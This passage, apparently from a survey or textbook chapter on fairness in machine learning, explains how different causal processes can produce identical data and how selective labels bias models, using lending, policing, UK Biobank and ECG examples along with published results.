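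In the other process, repayment depends only on an applicant's wealth, W, although one group is richer. The chance of repayment is

P(Y = 1 | W) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2W))

and the best score is simply W.

Group, repayment and best score have exactly the same joint distribution in both cases. When the lender knows R and G, the log odds of repayment are 2R + 2G, where 2R comes from the record and 2G from the group's overall rate. The chance of repayment is therefore 1 / (1 + e^(−2(R + G))), which is the wealth formula with R + G in place of W. Hardt and colleagues chose the spread of wealth within each group to match the spread of R + G.

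A score of 1 means an 88% chance of repayment in either case. If the score is based on wealth, anyone with that much wealth gets a 1. If it is based on the record and the group, the 1 could belong to someone from the favoured group with a middling record of 0. An applicant from the other group with the same record would score −1, a 12% chance of repayment. Hardt and colleagues say that using the record and the group seems like profiling, whereas using wealth does not seem directly discriminatory.

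A common fairness test, equalized odds, requires a model to have the same true positive and false positive rates in every group. The best score fails this test in both cases. In one case, correcting the score means using the record alone. In the other, it means subtracting a point from every member of the richer group and adding one for everybody else, regardless of their own wealth. An auditor who had only groups, outcomes and scores would recommend the same correction in both cases.

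Seeing the inputs would not help the auditor much. Hardt and colleagues point out that a dataset could contain all three features, with W = R + G in every row, and still be consistent with either process. To make progress, the auditor has to know what the columns mean.

### The same problem in medical images

In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) apply this reasoning to models that diagnose disease from scans. They sort biases in medical datasets by how a patient's group comes to be linked to the diagnosis, and give a fair and an unfair example of each kind.

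| What differs between groups | Fair example | Unfair example |
|---|---|---|
| How common the disease is | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Access to skin clinics differs by race, which distorts the rates in clinic data |
| How the disease looks | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs | Doctors in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages |
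| How someone labels it | Doctors consider age when they diagnose osteoporosis | Software labels X-rays from written reports and reads one language worse than another |

Whether a model should ignore a patient's trait depends on why that trait is linked to the disease. Training a model to ignore signs of age would make it worse at predicting Alzheimer's disease. Training one to ignore signs of race might improve its predictions about skin lesions in places where everyone has access to a clinic. Jones and colleagues suggest imagining an unbiased setting and asking whether the link would still exist there.

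They write that one could construct opposing causal models for any dataset, but they cite earlier work for this claim rather than prove it. Their examples are also hypothetical. Column headings would distinguish a brain scan from a photograph of a mole, so each pair shows two processes with the same structure rather than two histories of one dataset. The police example and the missing-data theorem are stronger evidence for the general claim.

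*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) restates the argument and examines methods that try to remove all information about a patient's group from what a model uses. Jones and Glocker proved that, when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, a method that removes group information the model would have used also loses information that helps it predict the labels. Such a method therefore tends to score worse on held-out rows, even when the link between group and label is an artefact of the records.

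In the sign town, for example, a model that ignored group would predict 20% for everyone, since police found drugs in 240 of 1,200 stops. It would do worse on held-out stops than the model that predicts 50% for group a and 14% for group b. But in the town as a whole, its prediction would be 6 points too high for each group, while the other model's is 36 points too high for group a and correct for group b.

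Psychologists who compare cultures face a similar difficulty. They often use statistical tests to check whether a questionnaire works the same way in different places. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* (Bulbulia, 2024) argues that these tests cannot assess biases from measurement or restricted samples, because these biases depend on causal relations that the tests do not examine.

### When the rows can rule out a process

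The argument requires only that different processes can produce the same rows, though often they produce different ones. In the town with two diseases, for example, complete records of the 1,000 residents, including who went to hospital, would show that diseases A and B are unrelated in the town but strongly related among patients. If admission were a common cause of the diseases, or a step between them, one would instead expect a link in the whole town that disappeared among patients. The complete records therefore suggest that admission is a collider. The hospital's own 190 records do not provide this evidence, because they leave out the people who stayed at home.

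This inference assumes faithfulness, which means that variables are unrelated only when the causal graph implies it, and not because two effects happen to cancel out. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) summarises the debate over this assumption. Defenders say that exact cancellation is very unlikely, and there are proofs that it almost never happens for some common families of distributions. Critics answer that some effects exist to balance others, as in biology or public policy. For example, a college might give applicants from poor schools just enough extra points to offset their disadvantage. Schooling and admission would then look unrelated, although two causal paths connect them.

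So independence tests can rule out some causal structures, and Jones and colleagues accept that these tests may be enough where only a few structures are plausible. Comparing data from several settings can exclude more. In the police records, however, group and drugs are associated under both explanations, so an independence test between them can't distinguish the two.

Fawkes and colleagues devised a different kind of test that combines a dataset with facts about the population. It concerns methods that estimate what a woman's data would have looked like if she had been born male. Most such methods assume that the women in a dataset, had they been born male, would on average look like the men in it. Suppose this assumption is true and men overall are twice as likely as women to enter the dataset. If birth sex is also as good as random in the general population, then each woman in the dataset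 would have been twice as likely to enter it had she been born male.

The Adult dataset contains roughly half as many women as men. It included everyone in the original census who worked some hours and earned over $100 a year, so a woman who met those conditions had a probability of inclusion of 1. Under the assumption, she would have needed a probability of about 2 had she been a man, which is impossible, so the assumption fails. Fawkes and colleagues needed the share of women in the population and the rule for inclusion to show this, and the dataset's rows contain neither. They also warn that passing the test is not good evidence that the assumption is true.

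Some processes are even harder to tell apart. Loftus and colleagues describe a rule that can be adapted to admissions. It accepts half of the applicants only if they belong to group A and the other half only if they belong to group B. Each group has an acceptance rate of 50%, just as if the decisions were coin tosses, yet changing any applicant's group would reverse the decision. Even an experiment that assigned groups at random would find no difference in the average rates. If the rule is a computer program, an auditor can run the same application twice, changing only the group, but cannot do this with an official's past decisions. *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out more generally that effects on a single person cannot be computed from observations, because nobody can observe the same person under both conditions.

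### Whether background knowledge is part of an audit

It may seem unrealistic to assume an auditor looks only at numbers. Luke Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, spotted the chest drains in the NIH X-rays because he knew what they were. Likewise, an auditor of police-stop data will know that officers choose whom to stop, and will wonder how they choose. Careful inspection of a dataset that includes this sort of thinking can reveal biases that no calculation would.

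This is partly a dispute about words, since nobody can compute such knowledge from the rows and it therefore falls outside a dataset audit, but the distinction also matters in practice. Suppose one auditor believes the police stop people at random and another believes they look for the sign. Each can explain every row, so neither can use the records to correct the other. One of them would have to interview officers or observe some stops.

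People's beliefs can also be wrong, as when nineteenth-century investigators attributed differences in lung capacity to biology. Jones and colleagues reply that every method for measuring or reducing bias relies on assumptions about causes, so it is better to write them down where others can challenge them. This seems right, although writing an assumption down doesn't make it more likely to be true.

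### Whether race and sex can be causes

The third step of the argument is straightforward in the police example, where a model's figure either matches the town's true rate or does not. In the lender and medical scan examples, the step depends on which causal paths count as fair, which people disagree about even when they agree on the facts.

In a well-known case from 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. Within departments, the rates were about equal, but women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Researchers who use causal graphs separate the direct effect of sex on admission from its indirect effect through the choice of department. Some consider only the direct effect unfair, because applicants choose where to apply. But the original study said that women were "shunted by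 their socialisation and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Loftus and colleagues comment that one can still judge the outcome unfair because of what led women to make those choices.

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) think this division is mistaken. Using a causal graph means assuming that one can change any arrow without changing the other arrows or the things they connect. Removing the arrow from sex to choice of department should therefore leave sex unchanged. They argue that it would not, because being a woman in a given society consists partly of such patterns, including which subjects people expect women to study.

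They compare sex with religion. Belief in the resurrection of Christ is part of what makes Catholicism what it is, rather than an effect of Catholicism. If all Catholics stopped believing in the resurrection and began going to synagogue on Saturdays, it would make little sense to say that the same cause now had different effects.

Their other example is an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it is not the particular wrong people call discrimination, because earlobes have no social meaning. If people with attached earlobes were also steered away from mathematics and treated as unsuited to it, rejecting them would be a different sort of act. On this view, sex discrimination is wrong because of the patterns that a causal graph treats as separate effects of sex. If women applied to the same departments as men, sex would have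 a different social meaning, so knowing how Berkeley would treat women in that case may not settle whether it actually discriminates.

Some defenders of causal methods, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, reply that something can be a cause even if nobody can change it. This does not answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who accept that one can imagine the change but say that it produces a different thing, just as removing a hydrogen atom from water leaves something other than water. Loftus and colleagues offer a more modest defence, treating a statement such as "if this person had been of another race" as a comparison between two hypothetical people who share the same background factors. The graph records the modeller's assumptions about those factors, and later studies may measure the factors and prove the modeller wrong. This is a good reason to draw the graph, but it does not show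 that the comparison captures what is wrong with discrimination.

Fawkes and colleagues accept causal graphs but doubt that the usual ones can answer such questions. They consider a law school applicant whose disability halves their study time. Someone who still earned good enough grades to apply is probably exceptional, and would have done exceptionally well without the disability. The usual models would instead replace this person with an average applicant who is not disabled.

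Fawkes and colleagues leave race out of their formal analysis because they find the analysis's assumptions too implausible for it. A child's race is correlated with the parents' education, income and neighbourhood, and it is unclear whether imagining the child as a different race means changing these too. They also proved that a predictor that is fair according to one of the usual causal models will give the same distribution of predictions to each group in the dataset. They argue that this is all such fairness guarantees when the model's assumptions fail. Anyone can check this from the data alone, so in such cases the causal model adds nothing to an ordinary audit.

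### How much of the argument survives

The dispute about race does not affect the police example. The 36-point error is the difference between the share of stopped people in group a who carry drugs and the share of everyone in group a who do. Neither share depends on what race is or whether it can cause anything. The arrow from race to being stopped represents how officers respond to the people they see.

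The argument is almost impossible to answer for outcomes that nobody recorded. Molenberghs and colleagues proved that for any account in which the missing outcomes differ from similar recorded ones, there is another that fits the recorded data equally well and in which they do not differ. Only facts or assumptions from outside the dataset can decide between the two. For other kinds of bias, a critic has to describe a specific alternative process that would produce the same rows, and independence tests will sometimes rule it out.

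Two processes can fit the data equally well without being equally likely. Few police forces choose whom to stop at random, so someone who knows a little about policing has good reason to suspect that the records came from a process more like the sign town's than the lottery town's. But the records alone can't prove the model right, as a police chief might claim, or wrong, as a critic might.

The lender's case is different because learning the true process may not end the disagreement. Two people could agree that repayment depends only on wealth and that past discrimination made one group poorer, but still disagree about whether it is fair to lend according to wealth.

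## Selection: who enters the data and whose outcome is recorded

Some people never enter a dataset. Others enter it without the outcome a model needs to learn, because an earlier decision determined whose outcome anyone could observe.

UK Biobank, a British health database used in more than 3,200 publications, shows how people select themselves into a sample. Between 2006 and 2010 it invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 5.5% of them took part. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) compared the participants with people in the 2011 census who would have been eligible. Of the participants, 4.4% reported poor health, compared with 9.3% in the census, although the participants were about 3.5 years older on average. People born before 1950 were about 5 percentage points more likely than younger people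 to report poor health in the census, but slightly less likely to in UK Biobank, presumably because older people in poor health seldom volunteered.

A bank may keep every application it receives, but its repayment records cover only the people it lent to. Outcomes recorded only for the people selected are called selective labels. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues described the problem in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their example. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge releases them. The released defendants are not a random sample, so it is hard to tell whether a model would decide better than judges do.

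A bank that keeps rejected applications knows the inputs, x, of the people whose outcomes are missing, whereas UK Biobank has no questionnaires from people who ignored its invitation. Many datasets lack both inputs and outcomes for the people they leave out, including the German credit data, which researchers often use to test fairness methods. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2020) points out that these data contain only people who received loans.

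### Whether selection bias needs a collider

Hernán and colleagues traced selection bias to a collider, such as hospital admission in the two-disease example. In *Selection Bias Without Colliders* (2017), Hernán described a form of selection bias that does not involve one.

Suppose half the people in a town are frail, and a drug lowers their risk of a heart attack from 20% to 10%. The drug does nothing for everyone else, whose risk is 2%, so across the town it would lower the average risk from 11% to 6%. But if frail people can't travel to the clinic that runs the trial, the trial will show no benefit. The drug doesn't affect who enters the trial, so entry is not a common effect of the drug and something else. There would be no bias if the drug had no effect on anyone, because the trial's result would then be correct for the whole town.

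Kenah (2020), in *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias*, argues that the collider account covers only biases that could arise even if the treatment did nothing. Kenah's definition starts from what would happen to each person under each treatment. A study that follows people over time is free of selection bias if, among people with the same treatment and the same relevant characteristics, entry is unrelated to the outcome they would have. Kenah proved that this definition includes every case covered by the collider account. It also includes every case covered by an older definition, which counts any systematic difference between an association in the sample and the same association in the eligible population as selection bias.

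Other epidemiologists, including Wijesuriya and colleagues, prefer to distinguish bias like the drug trial's from collider bias. Mathur and Shpitser (2024), in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, build on the same distinction and add that a treatment can change who is in the sample. For example, if employees with chronic illnesses stay at a company because it offers flexible hours, the scheme changes who is on its current staff. Lu, Howe and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of selection bias in the recent epidemiologic literature*, describe the concept of selection bias as still evolving.

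The dispute matters less for prediction, where the aim is to learn a rate and not the effect of a treatment. Kenah's simpler condition for prediction is that, among people with the same inputs, entry into the data must be unrelated to the outcome. When this condition holds, the selection part of a learned bias is zero. It can fail without a collider, and anyone who checked the causal graph only for colliders would then miss the failure. For example, a model trained on the untreated people in the drug trial, without frailty among its inputs, would learn a risk of 2% when the town's untreated risk is 11%.

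### When reweighting works

Even when the condition holds, averages over the selected people can be wrong. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for loans. Half have steady jobs, and 90% of that half would repay, compared with 60% of the other half. The bank lends to 400 people with steady jobs and 100 without, chosen at random from each half.

A model trained on the borrowers will learn the right rates, 90% and 60%. But 84% of the borrowers repay (420 of 500), and only 75% of all the applicants would. The bank can correct the overall rate by giving each borrower a weight of 1 / P(S = 1 | x), the inverse of the chance that someone with those inputs received a loan. Borrowers with steady jobs get a weight of 1.25 and the others get 5. The weighted number who repay is then 360 × 1.25 + 60 × 5 = 750, which is 75% of the 1,000 applicants.

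Now suppose that a loan officer interviews the applicants without steady jobs and favours those who have just received a job offer, but nobody records the offers. Of the 100 who get loans, 90 repay. The model then predicts that people without steady jobs are as reliable as everyone else, although 40% of those who applied would default if given loans. Reweighting doesn't correct the error. The estimated overall repayment rate is 90% with or without weights, because the weights match borrowers to applicants on steady jobs, which the bank recorded, but not on job offers.

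Van Alten's team used the census to calculate such weights for UK Biobank, based on age, education, housing, self-reported health and several other characteristics. Weighting raised the share of participants in poor health from 4.4% to 8.5%, close to the census figure. Across 21 associations between pairs of characteristics, it removed 87% of the bias on average. That test made the weights look better because they were built from the same characteristics. When the team calculated the weights without the two characteristics in each pair, weighting still removed about 69% of the bias.

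Reweighting also makes estimates less precise. Because a few unusual volunteers have to represent many people who stayed away, the half-million participants provide only as much information as a representative sample about a third of the size. Results on matters the census does not cover also cannot be checked. Weighting raised the estimated death rate among people who did no physical activity from 1.34 to 2.03 times that of the most active. The weighted figure is probably closer to the truth, but that depends on whether volunteers resembled non-volunteers in ways the census did not measure.

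Reweighting can't correct for people who had no chance of entering the data. In the sign town, the police never stopped anyone in group a without the sign, so the data contain no such people to weight more heavily. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* warns that standard corrections for sample selection often fail with selective labels, even when decision-makers used only recorded information. It proposes adding data based on cases that experts decide consistently. This is reasonable if the experts are right about those cases, but their records can't confirm that they are.

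### How the earlier decision was made

With selective labels, a lot therefore depends on what the earlier decision-makers knew. Goel and colleagues draw causal graphs with an arrow to the past decision from everything that influenced it, and work out which quantities can still be estimated from the remaining rows.

| What influenced the past decision | Is P(Y \| x, group) correct among the selected? |
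|---|---|
| Only recorded features and group | Yes |
| Also something unrecorded that affects the outcome only through recorded features | Yes |
| Also something unrecorded that affects the outcome directly | No |

The top row describes a fully automated decision, and the other two are typical of human decisions. For example, a judge may take into account that a defendant's family has come to court, which could also bear on whether the defendant reoffends. If nobody records the family's presence, a model trained on released defendants may learn the wrong reoffending rates, however many cases it sees. Giving the judge a computer's advice does not change the answers in the table. In all three cases, how common each set of features is among everyone cannot be estimated from data on the selected people alone, because the decision depended on those features.

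The table includes group membership because omitting it can distort a model's estimates. Suppose a lender's program used both applicants' features and their group, and members of one group later face discrimination at work that makes it harder for them to repay. The repayment rates are correct for each combination of features and group. But if a developer drops group from the inputs, as many do in the hope of being fair, the model will average over the groups in the wrong proportions.

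The direction of causation also matters. Goel and colleagues mostly assume that features cause outcomes, as when income affects repayment, but skill causes a test score. Suppose an interviewer rejects applicants who had private coaching, and nobody records the coaching. Among people with the same score, those without coaching tend to be more skilled, so a model trained on the people hired will overestimate the skill of applicants with a given score.

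To test how much missing rows could matter, Goel and colleagues deleted everyone from the Adult and Compas training data who had a low chance of the favourable outcome according to a simple model. They left the test data whole, then applied a method that rebalances training data between groups. On Compas, the gap between the groups' true positive rates in the test data was 0.23 with the deletions and 0.01 without them. On Adult, it was 0.13 with the deletions and 0.03 without them. The deletions depended only on recorded features. The damage would probably have been harder to repair if they had also depended on something unrecorded.

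Goel and colleagues also designed a procedure for hiring in stages that does not use quantities it cannot recover. At each stage, it uses only the chance of success given what the employer knows so far, and applies the fairness rule to the applicants present. On three datasets, it chose people about as accurately as a method given the distribution of features in the whole population. But the procedure still assumes that earlier recruiters did not act on unrecorded signs of success.

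### A rule that is fair only to past borrowers

A common way to make a lending model fairer is to set a separate cut-off for each group so that the groups have equal true positive rates, a criterion called equal opportunity. Developers can measure these rates only on past borrowers. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) studies what happens when developers apply the cut-offs to all applicants.

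For example, suppose groups a and b each have 200 applicants who would repay a loan, 100 with high credit scores and 100 with middling ones. In the past, the bank lent to all 200 in group a, but in group b it lent to all 100 high scorers and only 20 of the middling scorers. A new model accepts every high scorer and nobody else.

| Share of people who would repay whom the model accepts | Group a, past borrowers | Group b, past borrowers | Group a, everyone | Group b, everyone |
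|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off for both groups | 50% | 83% | 50% | 50% |
| Cut-offs adjusted on past borrowers | 50% | 50% | 50% | 30% |

The original model treats the groups equally, but among past borrowers it seems to favour group b, since 100 of the 120 good borrowers in that group have high scores. An auditor who trusted these figures would recommend a stricter cut-off for group b. After that change, the model would accept 60 of the 200 people in group b who would repay, and the auditor would judge it fair. If past decisions depended only on group and score, and the bank has kept the rejected applications, weighting each of the 20 borrowers with middling scores by 5 would correct the figures.

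Kallus and Zhou found the same pattern in a simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, where the chance of approval depended on the number of bank accounts and missed payments. Adjusting the cut-offs using only approved applicants always produced a harsher cut-off for the disadvantaged group than using all applicants. They also proved that, under certain conditions, the adjusted rule disadvantages the group that the earlier decisions treated more harshly.

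They then used real records of street stops by the New York police. They trained a model to predict whether a person suspected of carrying a weapon actually had one, and adjusted it so that it would wrongly target 11% of the innocent people in each racial group among those stopped. When they reweighted the stops to match the city's population by race and precinct, the estimated rates were no longer equal:

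- 11% of innocent white people;
- 14% of innocent Black people;
- 15% of innocent Black Hispanic people;
- 16% of innocent people in other groups;
- 20% of innocent white Hispanic people.

The figures for the city are estimates, because nobody knows which of the people who were never stopped had weapons. Kallus and Zhou had to assume that, within each race and precinct, features such as an officer's reasons for suspicion are as common among residents as among people the police stopped. That is unlikely, since officers stop people who look suspicious, so the exact percentages deserve little trust. The arithmetic of the lending example does not depend on them.

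### How a normal heart trace can seem dangerous

In these examples, the model's figures are too high or too low. Selection can also reverse a model's ranking, so that the people at greatest risk get the lowest scores. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) describes how this can happen and argues that it affects models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), traces of the heart's electrical activity.

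The models are meant to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Some forms are visible on an ECG, and one type of heart attack is defined by its ECG pattern. But unstable angina, in which the heart is short of blood but a blood test finds no damaged muscle, can occur with a normal ECG. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by catheterization, which means threading a thin tube into the heart's arteries, and they do this only for patients they are worried about.

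A patient with a normal trace will usually have the procedure only if something else is alarming, such as severe symptoms or an abnormal blood test. Disease often causes those signs, so among patients who have the procedure, a normal trace can be associated with disease. Having the procedure is a collider because the trace and the other signs both affect who has it.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose a share π of patients have a form of the disease that the trace cannot reveal, whatever their trace looks like. Among patients with a given trace, let a be the chance that doctors test someone who has this hidden disease, and b the chance that they test someone who does not. The odds of hidden disease, meaning the chance that a patient has it divided by the chance that they don't, are then

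**Among the tested:** π / (1 − π) × a / b

**Among the untested:** π / (1 − π) × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

If a is larger than b, testing finds the hidden cases, so fewer remain among untested patients. The effect is strongest for patients with normal traces, because doctors rarely test them without another reason, which makes b small.

Suppose 1,000 patients have normal traces and 1,000 have abnormal ones. In each group, 100 patients have hidden disease. Another 300 patients in the abnormal group have disease that the trace reveals. Doctors test 90% of the patients with abnormal traces. In the normal group, they test 80% of the patients with hidden disease and 5% of the rest.

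| Trace | Tested | Ill among the tested | Untested | Ill among the untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 125 | 80 (64%) | 875 | 20 (2%) |
| Abnormal | 900 | 360 (40%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |

A model trained on the tested patients will correctly learn that those with normal traces are more often ill. Its AUC is 0.55 on held-out tested patients, a little better than guessing, but 0.20 on untested patients, the people a hospital would want such a model to find.

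### The simulation

Schubert and colleagues studied the mechanism in a simulation where they knew everyone's true condition. The chance of visible disease rose with a signal available to the model. Hidden disease was unrelated to that signal but usually came with a clinical sign that only the doctors saw. Hidden cases made up 70% of all disease. They gradually changed the doctors' policy from testing half the patients at random to testing according to both the signal and the clinical sign.

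With random testing, a model trained on all disease ranked untested patients better than chance. As testing became more selective, its AUC fell, dropping below 0.5 about 60% of the way to a fully selective policy and reaching 0.38 once testing was fully selective. The researchers calculated the model's probabilities from the simulation's own rules, so they were always exactly right for the tested patients, and more data or a better learning method would not have helped. When the researchers kept testing fully selective and varied the share of hidden cases, the AUC fell below 0.5 once hidden cases made up about 35% to 40% of disease. Neither selective testing nor hidden disease reversed the ranking by itself.

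They also tried to repair the problem by weighting, this time with models fitted to simulated patients.

| Training method | AUC among the untested |
|---|---|
| All disease, no weights | 0.378 |
| All disease, weighted using the model's inputs | 0.378 |
| All disease, weighted using the true chance of being tested | 0.638 |
| Visible disease only, no weights | 0.638 |

Weights based on the model's inputs gave everyone with the same trace the same weight, so they could not change the share of ill people among tested patients with that trace, which is what the model learns. The true chance of being tested also depended on the sign that only doctors saw, so weights based on that chance reduced the influence of patients whom doctors had tested because of the sign. Real hospitals could calculate these weights only if they recorded everything that influenced the decision to test.

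### Results from two hospitals

Schubert and colleagues further trained three existing ECG models on real emergency patients who had undergone catheterization. The label was whether the patient had revascularization (a stent or bypass surgery) within ten days. On catheterized patients, the models reached AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770.

The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 emergency visits by patients who had neither catheterization nor a stress test. Nobody knew which of these patients had blocked arteries, so the researchers checked whether they had a major adverse cardiovascular event within 30 days, which happened after 12.7% of the visits. The AUCs ranged from 0.381 to 0.478 for these events and from 0.387 to 0.442 for deaths within 30 days, all worse than guessing.

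To find out whether hidden disease was responsible, they trained more models on patients in Chongqing, China, all of whom had had their arteries imaged. The Chongqing records distinguish the forms of the disease, so each model could learn a different one. The table gives each model's AUC for its own condition in held-out Chongqing patients and for major events among the emergency patients at the other hospital.

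| Condition the model learned | Own condition, Chongqing | Major events, catheterized | Major events, untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked artery (occlusion) | 0.866 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack defined by its ECG pattern | 0.908 | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that pattern | 0.737 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.402 | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.648 | 0.573 | 0.517 |

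In the tenth of untested patients with the lowest occlusion scores, 2.7% had a major event, compared with 30.5% in the tenth with the highest. For the unstable angina model, the share fell from 34.3% in the lowest-scoring tenth to 5.7% in the highest. The model for any acute coronary syndrome seems to have learned both patterns. Events were common among patients to whom it gave either very low or very high scores, and its overall AUC was close to that of random guessing.

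An audit restricted to catheterized patients would have found little wrong with the three revascularization models. The held-out patients had been selected in the same way as the training patients, so an AUC of 0.77 would have looked like evidence that a model was useful. Comparing patients by sex or age would have had the same limitation, because it would have used the same patients and labels. The warning sign was in the Chongqing records, where Schubert and colleagues tested the unstable angina model on acute coronary syndrome as a whole. Its AUC was 0.462, meaning that patients with higher scores were slightly less likely to have any form of the syndrome. An auditor could find this only because the hospital had recorded the different forms separately.

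### Other explanations for the reversal

The simulation shows that selective testing can reverse a ranking. The evidence that it did so in these hospitals is weaker, mainly because the researchers had to use a different outcome for untested patients. They acknowledge that a missed case of acute coronary syndrome need not lead to a major event, and that major events have other causes. For example, a patient dying of long-standing heart failure may have a very abnormal trace that does not suggest a blocked artery. A model trained to predict who will get a stent could rightly give this patient a low score, but the evaluation would count that score as a mistake.

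The results for catheterized patients offer a partial check because they use the same outcome as the results for untested patients. The unstable angina model was already worse than guessing among catheterized patients, at 0.402, so moving from tested to untested patients can explain only part of its reversal. This comparison is imperfect because catheterized patients often receive treatment that prevents later events.

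The Chongqing hospital's diagnostic categories may also have contributed. The hospital recorded unstable angina and heart attacks as separate diagnoses, so patients with heart attacks counted as negative cases for a model trained to detect unstable angina. They made up nearly a quarter of the negatives in the training data. Training on these labels could have led the model to give low scores to traces that looked like heart attacks, regardless of why doctors had tested those patients. This would not explain the failure of the three revascularization models, because many patients with heart attacks receive stents and so count as positive cases.

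Schubert and colleagues recommend training ECG models on conditions visible in the trace, or adding symptoms and blood tests to the inputs. The first option needs records that distinguish the forms of the disease, and the model will still miss unstable angina in patients with normal traces. They expect a similar problem with mammograms. One form of breast cancer often appears as tiny calcium deposits, while another can be invisible on the image and found through other scans or symptoms. A model trained on all biopsy-confirmed cancers would learn from both forms.

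## Whether biased selection produces a biased model

Police officers, judges and recruiters often decide who enters a dataset, and some of them are prejudiced. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, the economists Rambachan and Roth (2020) proved that for one common kind of data, the more prejudiced the past decisions were against a group, the more favourable the model's predictions are to that group. They call this bias reversal. It is the opposite of the common saying "bias in, bias out", which holds that a model trained on prejudiced people's records will be prejudiced too. AIhub's *A principled approach for data bias mitigation* (2026) makes the slightly more cautious claim that biased training data will probably lead to biased decisions.

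### How a lower bar for searching changes the data

The main example is police who search pedestrians for contraband such as drugs. Officers see recorded features, x, such as a person's age and the time of day, and an unrecorded feature, U, such as how nervously the person behaves. The variable R is 1 for members of a group the police are prejudiced against (the targeted group) and 0 for everyone else.

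Finding contraband is worth 1 to an officer, and each search costs c. Searching someone in the targeted group brings the officer an extra reward, τ, which measures prejudice. The officer therefore searches a person when

P(Y = 1 | x, U, R) ≥ c − τR

where Y = 1 means that the person is carrying contraband. A larger τ means that members of the targeted group need to look less suspicious before an officer will search them.

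Suppose each group has 1,000 people with the same recorded features, and c = 0.4. In each group:

- 100 people look very suspicious, and 50% of them carry drugs;
- 300 look slightly suspicious, and 20% of them carry drugs;
- 600 look ordinary, and 5% of them carry drugs.

In each group, 140 people, or 14%, have drugs. In the group that isn't targeted, the police search only the 100 very suspicious people and find drugs on 50. The outcome in the targeted group depends on τ.

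| Prejudice, τ | Bar for searching | People searched | Drugs found | Rate the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 15% | 400 | 110 | 27.5% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 1,000 | 140 | 14% |

A model trained on the people searched, without U, learns a rate of 50% for the group that isn't targeted in every case. If the police are not prejudiced, the model overestimates both groups' risk by 36 percentage points. As prejudice grows, the error shrinks for the targeted group only. At τ = 0.4 the police search everyone in that group, as they did with group b in the sign town, so the model's rate for them is correct.

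The general proof follows the same steps:

1. Take everyone in the targeted group with the same recorded features. Each has some chance of carrying contraband, which officers judge correctly from x and U.
2. The police search those whose chance is at least c − τ. The model learns the average chance among them.
3. If τ rises, the bar falls and the police search more people. Each newcomer has a lower chance than everyone they were already searching, or they would have searched the newcomer before.
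4. Adding numbers below the existing minimum can't raise an average, so the rate the model learns either falls or stays the same.
5. The bar for the other group does not depend on τ, so that group's rate does not change.

The rate can stay the same because a small amount of prejudice may not add anyone new. In the example, τ = 0.1 lowers the threshold to 30% without adding anyone.

The argument also applies when being selected is a benefit, as in hiring. A prejudiced manager may hire only the most impressive members of a group. These hires tend to do well at work, so a model trained on employees' performance will be too optimistic about the group's other applicants. Conversely, Rambachan and Roth note that if past decision-makers deliberately favoured a group, the model may be biased against it.

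The theorem compares predictions for the same group at different levels of prejudice. It does not show that the resulting model is fair, and Rambachan and Roth do not claim that it is.

### Three models from the same records

Suppose τ = 0.25 and the police keep a file on all 2,000 people. One column records whether officers searched each person. Another records whether they found drugs, and is blank for anyone they did not search. Three analysts could each train a different model on this file.

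| What the model predicts | Rows used | Targeted group | Other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a search finds drugs | People searched | 27.5% | 50% |
| Whether the police search the person | Everyone | 40% | 10% |
| Whether the police search and find drugs | Everyone, with blanks counted as "no drugs" | 11% | 5% |

The groups are equally likely to carry drugs, and all three analysts have the same file. The model trained on search results makes the targeted group look safer, while the other two make it look more dangerous, an effect Rambachan and Roth call bias inheritance. They proved that more prejudice can only raise the targeted group's figures in those two models. When officers lower their bar for searching the group, they still search everyone they would have searched under the higher bar, so the change can only add searches and finds.

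Both methods are common. Some hiring software learns to predict recruiters' past choices, and medical datasets sometimes count untested patients as healthy. In the example, counting unsearched people as innocent gives a rate of 11% for the targeted group and 5% for the other, so the targeted group's figure is closer to the true 14%. The harm comes from the difference between the two figures, because a system that used them to decide whom to search would concentrate on the targeted group.

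Rambachan and Roth present their results as a formal version of an argument from *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), by Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues. Kleinberg and colleagues argued that human bias enters a model through people's choices of outcome, inputs and training sample, so regulators should examine those choices. Developers will not necessarily choose a model that reverses prejudice. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) compares two models for a hiring firm. One predicts whether applicants are qualified and is trained only on those a prejudiced manager accepted. The other predicts the manager's decisions. In the paper's theoretical analysis, the firm does better with the second model once the manager's prejudice passes a certain level.

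### The simulation with New York police records

Rambachan and Roth illustrated their results with records from New York's stop, question and frisk programme from 2008 to 2013. The records covered more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches, but Rambachan and Roth used only searches of Black people and non-Hispanic white people. The recorded features were age, sex, build, and the time and place of the stop. They treated the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as a suspicious object, as U, so they hid it from the final models.

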